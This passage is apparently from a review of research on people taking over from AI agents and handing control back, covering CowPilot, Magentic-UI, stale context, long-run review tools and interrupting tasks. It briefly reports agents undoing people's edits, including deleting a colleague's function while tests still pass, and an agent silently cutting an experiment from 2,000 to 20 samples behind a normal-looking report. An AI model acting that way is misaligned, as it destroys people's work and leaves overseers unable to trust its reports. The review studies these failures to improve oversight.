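| Resume | Whether the agent will keep the new chairs | Whether to look for armrests in later orders too |

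If the agent checked the delivery date for the first chairs, it may not check again, and the new ones could arrive on Monday. It could also treat the unexpected chairs as a mistake and swap them back.

A new screenshot would show the agent what is in the basket now. It wouldn't show that the person wanted armrests.

### Telling the agent what changed

Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025), in *CowPilot*, built a browser extension that adds the person's actions to the agent's history:

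1. The agent proposes its next action, highlights the relevant part of the page and explains its reasoning. The action goes ahead after at most five seconds unless the person objects.
2. If the person pauses the agent and takes over, the extension records their clicks, typing and scrolling.
3. A language model removes irrelevant movements and translates the rest into the kinds of action the agent itself uses, each with a short description.
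4. When the person presses "resume", the agent reads these entries together with its own earlier actions.

In the example, the history would show that the person removed one product and added another, but the agent could only guess why.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype, also called Magentic-UI, whose window includes the agent's browser. A person can pause the agent and use the browser directly, and the interface shows a request to tell the agent about any changes. After the person returns control, a coordinating agent reviews progress before giving each instruction. If the old plan no longer works, it proposes a new one for the person to approve. A message from the person can include the reason for a change, which a log of clicks cannot, but people may forget to write one.

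The agent also needs to know which changes were the person's. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works in the design program Figma while a designer edits the same canvas. The first version detected changes but didn't record who had made them. It sometimes misread or reverted designers' edits, and those designers avoided intervening again. The second version, CLEO, lists the person's changes separately and revises its plan only if they conflict with it or point in a new direction. Twelve designers who used CLEO worked alongside it in about a third of 255 turns. The two versions were tested with different participants and tasks, so the study doesn't show how much the separate list contributed.

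Some gaps in the record are deliberate. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 agent systems and found that OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent stop taking regular screenshots in a mode meant for sensitive websites. This protects passwords and bank details, but it probably makes it harder to hand control back. After a person pays for the chairs, the agent has to learn, without seeing the card number, that the payment went through.

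### Replacing outdated information

Even an agent that knows about a change may keep using what it read earlier. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose configuration file sets the free-shipping threshold at 100 dollars. The agent reads the file, someone lowers the threshold to 50, and the agent then says that a 60-dollar order doesn't qualify.

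The test used 40 questions that agents had to answer from a set of files. A program restored the correct version of the relevant file just after the agent had read a false one. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly.

| What happened after the change | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| The agent received an alert that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
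| The agent had to look at a list of the changes before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| The system updated or removed the old text in the history | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models answered every question correctly when the files never changed, so the outdated text caused the errors. Updating the history also used 46 percent fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than making the agent look at the changes.

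The agents could only search and read files, and each question had a factual answer. In longer tasks, an agent may already have acted on the old information. If it had written code based on the 100-dollar threshold, correcting the number in its history would not correct the code.

Robots with a learned memory have a similar problem, but their memory isn't stored as text that a person could correct. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) reports that temporarily overriding a drone's policy can degrade the policy's memory and make the drone fly worse after the handback. Policies that received explicit information about the override performed better afterwards.

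### What people and agents achieved together

Ou and colleagues tested CowPilot on 27 web tasks, with three of the researchers acting as users. The agent ran on either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 8B.

| | Tasks completed | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task | Tasks in which the agent took the last step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 | 48% |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 | 52% |
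| Llama 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 | 4% |
| Llama 8B with a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 | 5% |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 | Not applicable |

People working with GPT-4o completed slightly more tasks than they did alone and took about a ninth as many steps. But the share of tasks in which the agent took the last step was only 4 percentage points higher than the share it had completed alone. If the agent mostly finished the same tasks in both cases, then getting control back rarely let it finish a task it would otherwise have failed, and the person usually finished those tasks instead. The averages can't confirm this because they combine tasks with and without a takeover.

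*ProSoftArena* (2026) tested full takeovers and handbacks in the code editor VS Code. An expert watched the agent, took over to correct serious errors and then returned control. Success rates on the harder tasks rose from 26.7 to 73.3 percent for GPT-5 and from 6.7 to 66.7 percent for Qwen2.5-VL, a weaker model. The experts took over an average of 2.9 times per task with GPT-5 and 3.9 times with Qwen2.5-VL, so the agents must often have continued after a handback.

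The people contributed a lot, however. They spent 48 seconds per task working with GPT-5 and 62 with Qwen, while people needed an average of 83 seconds to do an entire task at this level across all the professional software in the benchmark. The percentages are also consistent with a sample of only 15 tasks. When the agents had to request help themselves, they did so only 0.3 and 0.2 times per task, and their success rates rose by less than 7 percentage points.

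Magentic-UI's best-known results don't involve taking over the browser. Mozannar and colleagues used language models to simulate users on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, file reading and programming. By itself, the system answered 30.3 percent correctly. That rose to 42.6 percent with a simulated user based on a stronger model, and to 51.9 percent with one that had notes on how to solve each question.

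The simulated users could comment on plans and answer questions, but without tools they could not operate the browser. The user with notes also supplied the final answer to 18 percent of the questions, after the system failed to give one. The results therefore support asking a knowledgeable person for advice, but they don't show how well the agent resumes after a takeover.

A separate study with 12 real users did include takeovers. Each user supervised three tasks at once, such as ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium ticket prices. They took over when the browser agent was slow or had made a mistake, like choosing a Monday price instead of a weekend one. Some complained that the agent ignored their changes to the plan. Several wanted to correct an earlier step and rerun the task from there, much as some robot systems rewind before a correction. But rewinding the plan would not cancel an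 order the agent had already placed.

### How often people hand control back

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people who each completed 20 web tasks with CowPilot. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, and participants chose the other ten. The resulting collection of 400 trajectories is called CowCorpus. On the shared tasks, the agent took 7.1 steps on average and the person 1.6. On the tasks people chose themselves, the figures were 6.1 and 0.9. (These averages imply about 500 human steps in total, but the paper also gives a total of 1,476 and doesn't explain the difference.)

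For each person, the researchers calculated a *handback rate*. If the person took over $M$ times, and $b_e$ is 1 when the agent took at least one action after takeover $e$ and 0 otherwise, the rate is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{e=1}^{M} b_e.$$

Someone who took over four times and let the agent resume after three of them has a rate of 0.75. Guo and colleagues used this rate, together with how often, how much and when people intervened, to sort them into four groups:

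| Style | Interventions | Handback rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hands-off | None | Not applicable |
| Takeover | Few, usually late in the task | Low |
| Hands-on | Frequent, relatively late | Medium |
| Collaborative | Selective, short and earlier | High |

With only 20 people, the groups are small, and a larger sample might divide differently. The handback rate also doesn't measure success, because a single action after the takeover counts as a handback even if that action fails.

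Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict when a person would intervene, so the agent could ask at those moments. The best model found only 22 percent of the steps at which people intervened. Users still rated an agent with such a model 36.8 percent higher than the original agent, but only 4 of the 16 raters had also used the original.

### Comparing a handback with an uninterrupted run

None of these studies compares an agent's performance after a handback with an uninterrupted run from an equally advanced state. The nearest evidence comes from *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which let an agent work on a programming task up to a set point and then saved its history and files. The agent continued from there twice, once with nothing altered and once after a change that mattered to the task, such as an edit by a user or colleague, a new requirement or a tool that began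 to work differently.

All 17 systems did worse after the changes. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 67 to 25 percent. Of the runs it completed without a change, it completed only 30 percent when a change was made. For two types of change, no system ever succeeded both with and without the change: when a tool or login session changed, and when the agent's evidence, such as an earlier test result, was out of date.

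User edits were much less disruptive for some systems. Kimi K3 succeeded both with and without the edits in 63.5 percent of runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 60.8 percent. This is encouraging for handbacks, since people often edit files during a takeover.

But before a real handback, the person has usually corrected a mistake or completed part of the work, whereas these changes gave the agent more to deal with. The agent also had to meet extra requirements in the changed runs, such as preserving a colleague's work, so part of the drop occurred because the task was harder.

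While an agent was fixing a problem in Django, a widely used web framework, a colleague added a function to the code. The agent used the function at first, then deleted it while working on the fix. All 39 original tests still passed, so a team that checked only those tests after a handback would not notice that the agent had undone someone's work.

People can also interrupt an agent with new instructions without taking over. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), simulated users added, revised or withdrew requests during web tasks, and six strong models struggled to adapt effectively and efficiently.

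To test handbacks directly, researchers could save the agent's state when a person decides to intervene, then continue from that point in three ways. In the first, the agent carries on alone. In the second, the person makes a correction and hands control back. In the third, the person makes the same correction, but a new copy of the agent continues with only the original request and a short note. Comparing the first two would show what the takeover achieved, and comparing the last two would show whether the agent's old history helps or gets in the way. When one language model continued another's work, the effect of the earlier history depended on the models.

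### Coming back after a long run

Unlike the person in the chair example, who was watching, someone who leaves an agent to work for hours has to find out what it did before deciding whether to take over. *Omo* (2026) distinguishes three needs: keeping the agent's program running, finding the right piece of work again, and recovering its context, meaning the goal, the important changes and a sensible next step. A list of running agents helps the person find the work but leaves them to recover much of the context. *Omo* also cites an analysis of 10,000 programming sessions in which programmers rarely resumed editing within a minute and usually searched the code for context first. The analysis covered people returning to programming work rather than to an agent's report.

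For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who use agents for long tasks. All of them had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another said that a single wrong condition in the code had invalidated a whole experiment.

The Atlas tool displays an agent's run as a tree. Each branch is a direction the agent pursued, postponed or rejected, with the reason why, and links connect each result to the decisions that led to it. In a test, 14 researchers each reviewed two runs on topics they had chosen, one with Atlas and one with an ordinary chat window and file viewer. They had 20 minutes for each review. The runs had lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other items.

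Participants rated how well they could understand the agent's decisions at 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 without it (medians). They rated their workload, on a scale from 0 to 20, at 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without it. Both versions gave access to the full record, so the difference came from how Atlas presented it. Some participants found the two versions about equally useful for judging whether the results answered their question.

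These are people's own impressions, and a clear diagram can make someone feel well informed without helping them find a mistake. A stronger test would be to plant errors like the 20-sample limit in some runs and count how many people find them before resuming the agent.

In the Magentic-UI study, summaries made it easy for some participants to return to a task, while others struggled. One said that after missing a moment it was "hard for me to go back". Two suggested adding a summary of each task's current state. Such a summary could omit the most important decision, as summaries that one agent writes for another sometimes do.

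### Stopping halfway through a task

Suppose an agent is raising the price of 500 products by 2 dollars, and someone stops it during the 313th. There are at least three ways to stop:

- It can stop immediately. This is fastest, but nobody may know whether the 313th price changed.
- It can finish the current product first. The record is then clear, but one more change goes through after the person has said stop.
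- It can restore all the old prices. This is safest for the data, but customers may already have bought products at the new ones.

Feng and colleagues propose that regulators require controls for interrupting agents and taking over from them. They note that such controls depend on what happens to actions in progress, but leave open how a system should handle those actions. The best approach probably varies with the action. Stopping immediately is reasonable while an agent is reading a page, but could be harmful when it is halfway through moving files between disks.

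When the agent resumes, it may raise the 313th price twice if it can't tell whether that price has already changed. Telling it to set the price to 22 dollars, rather than to add 2 dollars, avoids this because setting the same price twice has no further effect. Agents would be easier to stop and restart if they used actions that are safe to repeat and recorded each one as it finished.

In one of Huang and colleagues' cases, a cancellation arrived after the agent had caused an effect outside its own files. The agent compensated for that effect, but its workspace still failed the final checks, which suggests that cancelling an action and leaving the rest of the work in order are separate problems.

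Magentic-UI is designed to avoid the need to undo actions. Its developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent always asks for the person's approval before uploading a file and never before scrolling. For a click, which may or may not be reversible, a language model decides whether to ask. Participants wanted to approve payments, but several thought approval was unnecessary for adding an item to a basket.

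Stopping an agent is also not enough if nobody can take over. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) uses the term *takeoverability* for whether the person taking over can identify the current version, get the necessary permissions, stop high-risk agents and restore service. It distinguishes this from whether the system can continue safely or wait in a controlled state while the usual person is away. A team could test both by asking someone unfamiliar with a project to stop its agents and get it running again.

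### What carries over from cars and cockpits

The experiments on driving and flying did not involve software agents, so the following comparisons are inferences.

Time pressure matters much less when a person can pause the agent. A driver has seconds before reaching an obstacle, but files stay as they are while a programmer reads them. CowPilot is an exception because a person has five seconds to judge each proposal before it goes ahead. Time pressure also returns when an agent manages something that keeps changing while the agent is paused, such as a website that customers are using.

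Accidental takeovers should also be less dangerous with software agents than with cars. A driver in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), an interview study, said that barely touching the brake pedal switches the automation off. An accidental click that pauses a browser agent usually delays it by a few seconds. Accidentally resuming the agent could be worse if its next action is to send an email.

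People are likely to be confused about who has control with software agents, as they have been with cars and aircraft. Drivers have switched off a car's steering without realising it, and a crew went on flying an approach with the autopilot disengaged. With an agent, a person might edit a file while it is still running, or wait for it while it is waiting for them. A clear display of who has control would help in both cases, and the agent could confirm a handback by stating what the person changed and what it will do next. The extra step does little harm when the task can wait.

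Like the autopilot before the China Airlines dive, an agent can hide a growing problem. If it reduces 2,000 samples to 20 without saying so, its report can still look normal. The pilots eventually saw the aircraft roll, but a wrong result may show no outward sign. Waiting until something looks wrong is therefore an even less reliable way to decide when to take over from an agent than from an autopilot.

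Loss of context may be worse for people supervising software agents than for drivers. A driver who looks up can see most of what matters on the road. A person returning to a long agent run may find hundreds of results that depend on choices made hours earlier, and someone supervising several agents has to keep several such histories apart. Supervisors have more time than drivers to take over, but it helps only if they use it to reconstruct those choices.

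Loss of practice could also be worse, because many people who use software agents, unlike airline pilots, have no regular training in working without them. Studies of pilots suggest that lack of practice harms their ability to keep track of a situation more than their manual control. If this is true of programming, people might still be able to write code but find it harder to work out what a large program is doing and where it has gone wrong. None of the experiments with software agents followed people for long enough to test this. An employer could test it by regularly giving programmers half-finished agent work and measuring how long they take to find a known fault without the agent's help.
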